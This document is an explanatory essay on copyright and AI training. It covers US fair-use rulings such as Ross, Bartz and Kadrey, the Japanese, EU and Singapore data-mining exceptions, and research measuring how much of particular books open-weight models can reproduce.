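The copyright scholar Matthew Sag objected to Bibas's 2025 ruling because Ross's users never received the headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) called it puzzling that Bibas found no transformation while accepting, under the third factor, that the tool's output did not replicate the headnotes. If copyright protects expression and the output contained none of the headnotes' expression, it isn't obvious what the tool took from Westlaw's readers.

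Cendali answered that visibility mattered in the Google case only because people might have read the snippets instead of the book. People use headnotes to find cases, so a tool can replace headnotes without displaying any. This is a persuasive account of how customers behave, but it creates a problem for copyright law, because finding cases is a function and copyright protects only the editors' wording. Under a strict expression test, a court would ask whether a lawyer who used Ross got any of that wording, and the answer would be no.

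Ross also relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade made video games and wanted its cartridges to work on Sega's Genesis console. Sega's cartridges contained machine code, which people cannot read, so Accolade's engineers copied it and translated it back into readable form to find out what the console required. They then wrote their own games. The Ninth Circuit held that this intermediate copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect.

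Ross and Accolade both copied protected material behind the scenes and sold products that didn't contain it. Bove distinguished the cases at the June hearing by noting that humans could not read Sega's machine code, but Ross's employees could read court opinions. Ross didn't need to copy headnotes to learn what the law said. Davies replied that the Ninth Circuit required a legitimate reason, not strict necessity, and mentioned the time pressure on start-ups. Montgomery-Reeves's opinion, as quoted by Brinsa, rejects that argument: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

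Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Bibas had drawn the same distinction. It leaves open what necessity would mean for a large language model. A developer could write 25,000 legal questions without Westlaw, but nobody could write enough original prose to train a chatbot, so a chatbot developer can claim to need huge quantities of existing text. That doesn't mean the developer needs any particular novel, or that it can't pay for some novels. Necessity therefore depends on whether a court considers the one work in dispute or the whole collection.

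The most recent precedent Ross can cite involves UpCodes, an online research platform. Without permission, UpCodes put online building standards that the American Society for Testing and Materials had written and local governments had made part of their building law. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit agreed with a trial judge that UpCodes would probably succeed with a fair use defence. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges pointed to a 2023 ruling in Washington that had found fair use in a case brought by the same organisation. Less than three weeks later, the court ordered both sides in the Ross case to write briefs on what the decision meant for them, according to the Third Circuit's docket entry in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026).

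Davies argued that the UpCodes decision required the court to reverse Bibas's ruling outright. He said Ross had the easier case on the expression test because it had displayed only public judicial opinions, while UpCodes had displayed the standards themselves. He also read the decision as requiring concrete figures on lost sales, whereas Thomson Reuters had offered anecdotes and advertisements. Cendali read the same decision as requiring the company that did the copying to prove there was no harm.

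A better explanation for why the UpCodes decision did not help Ross may be what each company copied. UpCodes copied standards that are part of the law, so anyone who wants to know what a building code requires has to read them. Ross copied headnotes, which nobody has to read to know what a court decided. UpCodes made the law easier to get, but Ross had the law for free before it copied anything.

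Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues instead that the court misapplied merger. Under that rule, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect any of them, because protecting the wording would effectively protect the idea itself. "A contract requires offer and acceptance" may be an example. Headnotes come close to qualifying because editors are supposed to stay near the court's words.

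At the argument, Cendali said that if everyone in the room wrote a headnote for the same case, the results would probably differ. Montgomery-Reeves mentioned editors reducing a full paragraph to a short summary, and Bove noted that even Ross's chosen example of a near-verbatim headnote had joined parts of three sentences. The opinion left aside headnotes that copy a court word for word, since none of the 2,243 did. The merger objection is therefore strongest for headnotes this ruling does not cover. It still has some force for the others, because the law on a point can limit a summary's wording quite tightly without dictating every word.

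Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three-judge panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

### Books and chatbots

The court limited its ruling to the kind of tool Ross had built, which "cannot generate original expression", in words that Mills quotes. The two California rulings, both from June 2025, concern systems that can generate original expression.

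In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, discarding the originals, and had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It kept both kinds in a permanent internal library. Judge William Alsup called the use of books to train Claude "exceedingly transformative", comparing it to a person reading widely to learn to write something different. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, and Alsup said the case would have been different if it had.

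*Kadrey v. Meta* was decided two days later. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria compared the purposes more directly, noting that people read books for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit an email, translate a passage or write a sketch. He found the use highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but mainly because these authors had brought little evidence of harm. He expected developers to lose many other cases, chiefly because AI-generated works can compete with the originals without copying them.

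Alsup had seen Bibas's ruling and did not disagree with it. At the Third Circuit argument, Cendali quoted him as saying that training a tool for finding court opinions on a competing system "was not transformative". Alsup thought Claude was different because it generated new text.

| | *Ross* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer copied | Headnotes | Books | Books |
| Purpose of the copied works | Finding relevant law | Reading | Entertainment or education |
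| Purpose of the copying, as the judges described it | Finding relevant law | Generating new text | A tool with many functions |
| Transformative? | Minimally, at best | Exceedingly | Highly |
| Lost fees for training licences | Counted as harm | Not counted | Not counted |

The judges did not all describe the use at the same level. Montgomery-Reeves focused on what customers used the product for rather than on the training. If she had described Ross's training as Alsup described Claude's, she might have written that the model learned how legal questions relate to legal answers and applied this to rank texts outside its training data. If Alsup had taken the customer's point of view, he would have had to ask what people use Claude for. Some use it to write stories they want to read, which is also a reason people buy novels.

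The different treatment has a reasonable defence. Ross had one purpose, which matched Westlaw's, while chatbots have thousands, most of them unrelated to novels. If a judge must describe the purpose of the whole system in a phrase, "writing stories" covers only a small part of it. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists other differences that favour Ross's opponents, including its direct competition with Westlaw. Two facts in that comparison favoured Ross. The legal summaries it copied had little creativity, and its tool did not generate text.

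But this defence oddly rewards breadth. If Ross had trained a general chatbot on the same headnotes and sold it for drafting letters, planning holidays and finding cases, Westlaw could lose the same customers, yet only a small share of the system's purposes would compete with Westlaw. Davies came close to making this point when he told the judges that Ross could have generated answers but chose to quote opinions because it did not want to make things up. That choice made it easier to see that Ross's purpose was the same as Westlaw's.

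The choice of description also affects the fourth factor. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training-licence fees as harm. Chhabria thought the argument circular, and Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to that market. The Third Circuit counted a similar market for headnotes. These approaches are consistent if an owner can charge for uses that serve the work's own purpose but not for transformative ones. Under that rule, a court will find little licensing harm if it calls training transformative and more if it calls training a substitute. Davies linked the two factors when he said that a transformative use "narrows the question in Factor 4". So the first and fourth factors are not independent evidence for training licences.

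### Pirated copies

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about copies that came from pirate sites. Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use with its own purpose. He held that scanning a book Anthropic had bought was fair because it replaced the paper copy with a single digital one. Downloading pirated copies to keep in a general library was not fair, because Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept some copies after deciding never to train on them. He doubted that any developer could justify piracy by pointing to a later fair use.

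Chhabria judged the downloads together with the training because he thought they had the same purpose, since Meta had copied the books to train Llama. He thought the pirate sources could still matter if they showed bad faith or if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, but the authors had offered no evidence of such help. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

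The purpose test applies here too, and its result depends on whether the library is treated as part of the training or as a separate use. If it is a step toward training, it shares the training's transformative purpose, but if it is a separate use, its purpose is to own books without paying for them, which substitutes for buying them. Alsup had better evidence for treating the library separately, since Anthropic kept books it did not intend to train on, but his doubts went further than those facts required.

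A law firm that had invested in Ross let it try the firm's Westlaw login after Ross had heard that this would break Westlaw's terms, and an employee posed as a solo lawyer to ask about an account. In a footnote to the Ross opinion, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that good faith, to the extent it still matters in fair use, weighed against Ross.

Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book covered, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Mills reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling that training was fair use.

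### The Copyright Office and the administration

The U.S. Copyright Office had considered most of this in its May 2025 report, a month before the California rulings. It treated training as most transformative when the model is used for research or limited to a task that doesn't substitute for the original works, such as a language model that learns from books and articles and then moderates online comments. It treated training as least transformative when the model produces output substantially similar to the works it learned from. Most general models fall between the two. The Office thought that training one on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but that training on a particular kind of work to make content for the same audience would be modestly transformative at best.

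This approach handles Ross's hypothetical chatbot better than a single verdict on the whole system would, because it considers how the developer deploys the model. A company could successfully defend letter-drafting but lose on case-finding, even if both use the same weights. The approach is harder to apply to the training copies, since a developer makes them once, often before anyone knows all the model's uses. A court would have to decide which later uses count against the original copying, and how heavily.

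The Office also rejected two common defences of training. It disagreed with developers that models extract only unprotected information about language, because models learn how writers choose and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and documents, which is where expression lies. It also rejected the comparison to human learning, because a student doesn't make a perfect copy of every book and then learn from all of them in a few weeks. The Office thought that knowingly using pirated collections should weigh against a developer without deciding the case, a position between Alsup's and Chhabria's. It was closer to the Third Circuit on licensing, since it would count lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

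The report doesn't bind judges or represent the administration's position. The Office released a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025, and the next day President Trump dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter. In July, Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book their systems learn from. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, but it acknowledged opposing arguments and supported leaving the question to the courts. Ross tried to use the government's views by pointing the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support fair use, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

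### What the pending cases can take from Ross

Two other disputes may test these descriptions on systems that do generate text. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 21 October 2026. The larger dispute, *In re OpenAI*, combines several suits against OpenAI before Judge Stein. They include a class action that the Authors Guild brought in September 2023 with authors including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, and a suit that *The New York Times* filed that December. The two sides finished their written arguments on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in November 2026.

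The news publishers can use Montgomery-Reeves's method almost unchanged. People read a newspaper to find out what happened, and some now ask ChatGPT for the same reason, so the training step between the articles and the answers should not change the purpose. The publishers can also cite her view that a market for training data can count in the fair use analysis before it is fully established, and there are many more licensing deals for news than there were for headnotes. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks Montgomery-Reeves's analysis hurts generative AI developers' case.

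OpenAI maintains that its products do not substitute for the news organisations' own, and its facts differ from Ross's. ChatGPT writes new text and does many things that a newspaper does not, whereas Ross told customers to choose between it and Westlaw. OpenAI's need for text at scale is also more like Accolade's need for Sega's code than Ross's wish for a shortcut. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reach of the Third Circuit's reasoning to be tested almost immediately, even though the judges stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case.

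The comparison with Ross is weaker for the novelists. Few people can use ChatGPT to get the next instalment of a Martin novel, and a general request for a story matches any one book less exactly than a request for a case matches Westlaw. The novelists' argument for a shared purpose would have to rest on stories as a class of product, whereas the newspapers can point to particular reports on particular days.

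Judge Stein may draw on the Third Circuit's reasoning but does not have to follow it. The Second Circuit decisions that do bind him held that Google's snippets were fair use but TVEyes's clips were not.

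## Laws that permit analysis but not enjoyment of the work

American judges decide fair use after the copying has happened, and the appeal ruling against Ross came five years after the company closed. Lawmakers in Japan, the European Union and Singapore have written exceptions into law, so developers know in advance which copies need no permission. The drafters couldn't know what later AI systems would produce, so hard cases now depend on a few phrases in each law.

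### Japan's enjoyment rule

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone use a work, by any method and as far as necessary, unless the aim is to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. One example listed in the article is data analysis, meaning the extraction, comparison or classification of elements from a large number of works. The legal scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno traces the rule to 2009, when Japan became the first country with an exception for this kind of analysis. Parliament widened it in 2018. According to Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, the change was meant to promote innovation by freeing uses that do not significantly affect a work's market.

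AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* defines "enjoyment" as satisfying a viewer's intellectual or mental desire through viewing the work. Someone who reads an article about a bridge to learn about the bridge enjoys it in this sense, even if they take no pleasure in the prose. Using software to compare the article with a student's essay for plagiarism is not enjoyment, and neither is playing a film to check the colours on a new television. The reasoning is that people pay for works in order to read, watch or hear them, so a use that gives nobody that experience should cost the owner little.

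Under the article's proviso, the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the way the copier uses it. The standard example is a database that its owner sells for AI training. A developer who copies it without paying may have no interest in reading it, but has still taken the product that the owner sells. This idea of licensing harm is narrower than the Third Circuit's in the Ross case, because the owner normally has to be selling the data for analysis already. Experts advising the government extended the proviso to some websites that block crawlers, where the evidence suggests that the owner plans to sell such a database.

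A legal subcommittee of Japan's Cultural Council published its "General Understanding" of AI and copyright on 15 March 2024 (Aoki, 2024, *General understanding on AI and copyright in Japan*). The government did not want to wait for court precedents to accumulate, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. The draft received nearly 25,000 comments, according to the National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024). The document does not bind judges, who may interpret the law differently.

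Ueno explains that Japan's exception is lost when a use is aimed at enjoyment of the work as well as analysis. A chatbot's harmless uses therefore do not help a developer that also wants the model to reproduce the expression of particular works, whereas in the United States thousands of harmless uses can make one competing use look minor.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, issued a list of such cases in August 2024, and teaching material from AXIES, an association of Japanese universities, reproduces it. One case is deliberate overtraining, in which a developer trains a model repeatedly on a few works so that it will generate similar ones. For the bridge article, that would mean training until the model almost always wrote "humming" after "The bridge had been". Another is feeding works to a model through retrieval to generate something similar. The same retrieval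 system could stay within the exception if its operator wanted only the facts. The Agency also lists training on one creator's works to generate that creator's expression.

### Mining and opting out in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining but does not mention enjoyment. It defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

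Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as libraries, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners cannot refuse. Article 4 lets everyone else, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the copyright owner opts out by expressly reserving their rights. Owners can opt out without showing that the mining would reduce their sales, so the opt-out does not distinguish transformation from substitution.

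The definition leaves open whether training a generative model counts as mining. Training analyses text, and the weights hold information about patterns in it, but the developer's goal is a model that writes. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, thinks the mining exception generally permits training, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He gave this view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November in Like Company's case over answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. He considered the question hypothetical in that case because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and his opinion does not bind the court. A Munich court had taken a narrower view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the exception covers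 copies made to build a training set but not the training itself.

Both articles are also subject to the three-step test, which EU law shares with international copyright treaties. An exception may apply only

1. in certain special cases,
2. where it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and
3. where it does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

A copyright exception can fail the three-step test if it is not limited to a special case. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel rejected a US exemption that let bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying, because it covered most such businesses. Kangxin's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* argues on similar grounds that no mining exception could cover every kind of AI training and still pass. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* disagrees, arguing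 that training fits the directive's definition and that judges must apply the three steps to individual cases. Szpunar also concluded that the test does not require a narrower reading of the exception. He may be right about the exception in general, but a judge could still refuse it to a developer whose model takes over one author's market.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The first European dispute to test these exceptions on AI data began when Robert Kneschke, a Berlin photographer, sued the German nonprofit LAION over one photograph. LAION publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description, which developers have used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of Kneschke's picture from the website of the stock agency that sold his work.

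CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) describes what LAION did with the picture. LAION started from an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the description matched. It discarded the pairs that didn't match well enough and kept the address and description for the rest. The published dataset contains no images, so it would do as well on the expression test as the libraries' page-number search.

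The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit in September 2024 under the research exception. It rejected the idea that training data falls outside mining. *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* explains that the judges noted that the EU's AI Act refers to the Article 4 opt-out in its rules for developers of general-purpose models, which implies that lawmakers thought of training as mining. Pesch (2025) points out in *The case of LAION* that the case concerned only preparing a dataset.

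Hamburg's higher court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, relying on both exceptions. It held that checking whether a picture matches its description is itself an analysis that yields information, so it didn't matter whether training an image generator would also count as mining. On the research exception, the judges accepted that creating the dataset was applied research, even though companies could use the result.

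The two Hamburg courts differed over the opt-out. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", and German law recognises a reservation for online works only in machine-readable form. The lower court did not decide whether the agency's reservation was effective, but thought there was a good case that it was. The appeal judges accepted that Kneschke could rely on his agency's reservation, but not that a sentence in ordinary language was enough. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), the ruling means that a machine must be able to interpret the reservation automatically, not just capture the text.

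Kneschke had to show that machines could interpret the agency's sentence in 2021, and he failed. Any current chatbot could, so the same wording might be an effective opt-out today. A site owner who wants certainty can use robots.txt, a file that lists, in a fixed format, the pages crawlers should leave alone. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study funded by Meta, also concludes that opt-outs need a standard machine-readable form to work.

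The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so LAION needs an exception. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large quantities of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of mining. The German statute favours LAION on this point because it defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works. Koch said the judges would have to refer any unresolved question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that a referral looked likely. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for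 the decision.

Kneschke sells stock photographs, and image generators can now produce pictures that customers might buy instead of his. The German judges have not had to consider that harm, because LAION only matched pictures to captions and other organisations trained the generators. If courts judge each organisation's copying separately, a company that builds a dataset can defend its copying as analysis, even though generators trained on that dataset may later take customers from photographers.

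### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". This includes using a work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of information, and the Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images. Companies may rely on the exception, and copyright owners cannot exclude it by contract. The copier must have lawful access to the work, must not use the copy for anything else, and may share it only to verify the results or for collaborative research.

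The United Kingdom has a much narrower exception, which the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) describes as covering text and data mining for non-commercial research. The government had favoured an EU-style opt-out for AI training but dropped it as its preferred option on 18 March 2026. The committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote in a letter dated 13 October, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended, and asked which minister was now responsible. *Getty v. Stability AI*, which went to the Court of Appeal in November, will not resolve every open question either, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

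### Three uses under each rule

Suppose one company runs a plagiarism checker, another trains a general chatbot, and a third buys all twelve of a living author's novels and tunes a model on them until it writes like her.

| Rule | Plagiarism checker | General chatbot | Model tuned on one novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Allowed | Allowed, unless the developer also aims at enjoyment | Depends on whether the aim is her expression or her style |
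| EU, Article 3 | Research bodies only | Research bodies only | Research bodies only |
| EU, Article 4 | Allowed, subject to opt-outs | Probably allowed, subject to opt-outs | Unclear, even without an opt-out |
| Singapore | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| UK | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The plagiarism checker clearly passes the purpose test, yet a European newspaper can opt out of having its articles copied for it, and a British company running one needs permission to make its copies. A checker that shows customers the matching passage needs a separate justification for the display, because the EU mining exceptions cover only copying. Japan provides one in Article 47-5, which permits small displays alongside the results of a search or analysis.

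For the chatbot, Japan's wording avoids a problem that divided the American judges. People enjoy stories that chatbots write, but Article 30-4 applies to enjoyment of the expression in the work that the developer copied. A child who hears a new bedtime story enjoys that story's expression, not the expression in the copied stories. The exception should therefore hold as long as the developer does not intend the chatbot to reproduce stories from its training data. The Japanese rule thus combines the purpose test with the expression test.

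The law's wording helps least when a model is tuned on one novelist. Under the Japanese guidance, the company loses the exception if it wants to reproduce her creative expression, such as distinctive passages that recur across her books. If it wants only short sentences and gloomy weather, it is imitating her style, which copyright does not protect. The training procedure may be identical in both cases. The subcommittee generally thought that competition from books in a similar style does not trigger the proviso, though some members thought it could if the output replaced demand for a particular creator's works.

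European judges would have to decide whether tuning a model on twelve novels generates "information", and whether a model made to replace one writer passes the three-step test. The novelist can avoid this dispute by opting out, but only for future copying. In Singapore the company could say that her novels are examples of a type of information and that tuning improves how its program handles that type. The Act does not say how narrow a type can be, but one woman's books seem a much narrower type than the Act's example of images.

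A Japanese judge deciding whether a company aimed to reproduce expression or only style need not rely on the company's stated intent. The subcommittee thought that if a model often produces output similar to its training data, this could be evidence that the developer aimed at enjoyment of the works when training it. Proving purpose may therefore require measuring how much of the novels the model reproduces.

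## How much of a work can be recovered from a trained model

A Japanese judge assessing a developer's purpose and an American judge applying the Google Books ruling would both need to know how much of a work a model can reproduce. Researchers can now calculate this for a particular book when the developer publishes the model's weights. They find that models can reproduce almost nothing of most books but nearly all of a few.

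Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Memorisation is therefore a property of the weights, whether or not any user ever asks for the text. Because nobody can read the text off the weights, researchers detect memorisation by extraction, which means deliberately getting the text out of the model. Extracting a long enough passage shows that the weights encoded it, but a passage that researchers fail to extract may still be there.

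### From yes or no to a probability

In the usual test, discoverable extraction, researchers take a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and give the model the first 50 tokens. The model continues by taking the most probable next token at each step, and the test succeeds only if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Fifty tokens, or about 37 English words, is the field's standard minimum, according to Cooper (2026) in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Shorter matches can be coincidence, since a model might write "two cups on the table" without having been trained on a novel that contains those words. Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, co-wrote most of the studies described here, so they are not independent of one another.

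Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test misses a lot of memorized text. In one of their examples, the model matched the first 36 tokens of the original's second half. The original's next token was only the model's second choice, so the test took the first choice instead, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Under a common form of that procedure, the same model would have produced the whole passage in 16.2 percent of attempts.

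Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where p₁ is the probability of the first token after the prompt, p₂ the probability of the second token once the first is in place, and so on. A computer can work this out in one pass over the known text, without generating anything.

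Suppose a model gives every token in a 50-token passage of the bridge article a probability of 0.99. The probability of generating the whole passage word for word is then 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, so the model reproduces it in about 60 percent of attempts. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the probability for the whole passage falls to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about one attempt in 194.

The number of attempts n that gives someone a chance q of seeing the passage at least once is

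n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

A 95 percent chance takes 4 attempts in the first case and 580 in the second. The chance of an exact copy also falls with length. At a probability of 0.99 per token, a model would reproduce all 1,200 tokens of the article perfectly about once in 170,000 attempts. To recite something as long as a book, it has to be almost certain of nearly every word.

Exact matching also undercounts copying, because a copy with one comma changed is still a copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early version of Llama had a 14.3 percent chance of producing a passage exactly, and chances of 14.8 and 6.7 percent of producing two slightly altered versions of it. Nearly 36 percent of attempts would therefore produce the passage with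 at most small changes. Among Wikipedia passages tested on the open model OLMo 2, allowing for small differences raised the share counted as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The most detailed evidence on individual books comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues' *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025, revised July 2026). They tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They picked 100 books at random and selected the other 100 deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

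For each book, they moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half of each window given the first half. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping windows. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand attempts on average. A model reaches that threshold if it averages about 87 percent probability per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable passage.

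Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, reached about 96 percent coverage of the first Harry Potter novel. The table shows how coverage changes with a stricter threshold and differs between two novels that were both in the training data of all three models.

| Model | Book | Coverage, passages with p of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
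|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

*Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case that Meta won in 2025. Most of the other plaintiffs' books also showed little memorisation, with exceptions such as Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

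An average can hide large differences in how much of each work a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Earlier research mostly reported averages of this kind. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite estimates from 0.1 to 10 percent of training sequences and warn that each depends on the model, data and method.

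High coverage doesn't mean that a user can get the whole book out of the model. The sliding window supplies 50 real tokens before every passage, so anyone rebuilding a novel this way would already need half of its text. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, using a procedure that searches for the most probable continuation. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Many of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

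The same approach yielded hundreds of pages of *1984*. It failed with *Sandman Slim*, where the model wrote a different passage but named the hero correctly.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. Cooper considers it well established that some commercial models have also memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted material.

### Why models memorise some works and not others

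Repetition is a known cause of memorisation. Each extra copy of a passage in the training data can further raise the probability that the model produces the same words. Popularity probably increases memorisation partly because people copy famous passages all over the web. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain well-known quotations.

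Repetition also makes it harder to tell where a model got its text. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but the model could reproduce four short stretches of the Coates book. They included a passage from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes. Recovering words that appear in a book therefore doesn't prove that the developer copied the book. The counterfactual test addresses whether the model would have produced those words without the book.

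Larger models generally memorise more. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised much less of the Coates book than the 70-billion-weight version. This doesn't hold for every work. In the strictest column of the table, the small Pythia model scores slightly higher on *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1, although both scores are tiny.

Developers' choices affect memorisation, as do model size and repetition, although outsiders often can't tell which choices made the difference. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6 percent in Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 and 4 percent in a model from DeepSeek. Alibaba and DeepSeek may not have trained on the whole novel. But Meta trained every version of Llama in the study on Books3, and newer versions typically memorised more than older ones of the same size.

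### Memorised text that nobody could extract

The 0.1 percent threshold was deliberately cautious. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) looked for a better-grounded one based on how often a model reproduces text that it can't have seen. They illustrate the need for this comparison with an absurd test in which a researcher types a line from a television script and asks a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot will repeat the line, but it will also repeat a sentence made up that morning, so its success rate on famous lines can't show memorization without the rate on new ones for comparison.

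One study compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2's training cutoff with 5,000 from entries dated after it. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a passage would count as memorised only if it scored higher than the 50th-highest unseen passage. When the model had to complete only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54 percent of the older passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be due to predictable text. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the one supposedly unseen passage that matched was text the model had seen.

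For books, the researchers paired a title from Books3 with a newer book by the same author. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published after Meta had finished collecting Llama 3.1's training data. The researchers removed quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because Llama could have learned those elsewhere. They then used the highest remaining probability as the threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ across the book pairs.

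With thresholds that low, a passage can show clear evidence of memorisation and still be practically impossible to obtain by repeated prompting. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Measured with these thresholds, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would produce only 12.3 percent of the novel word for word, or 18.7 percent allowing for small differences.

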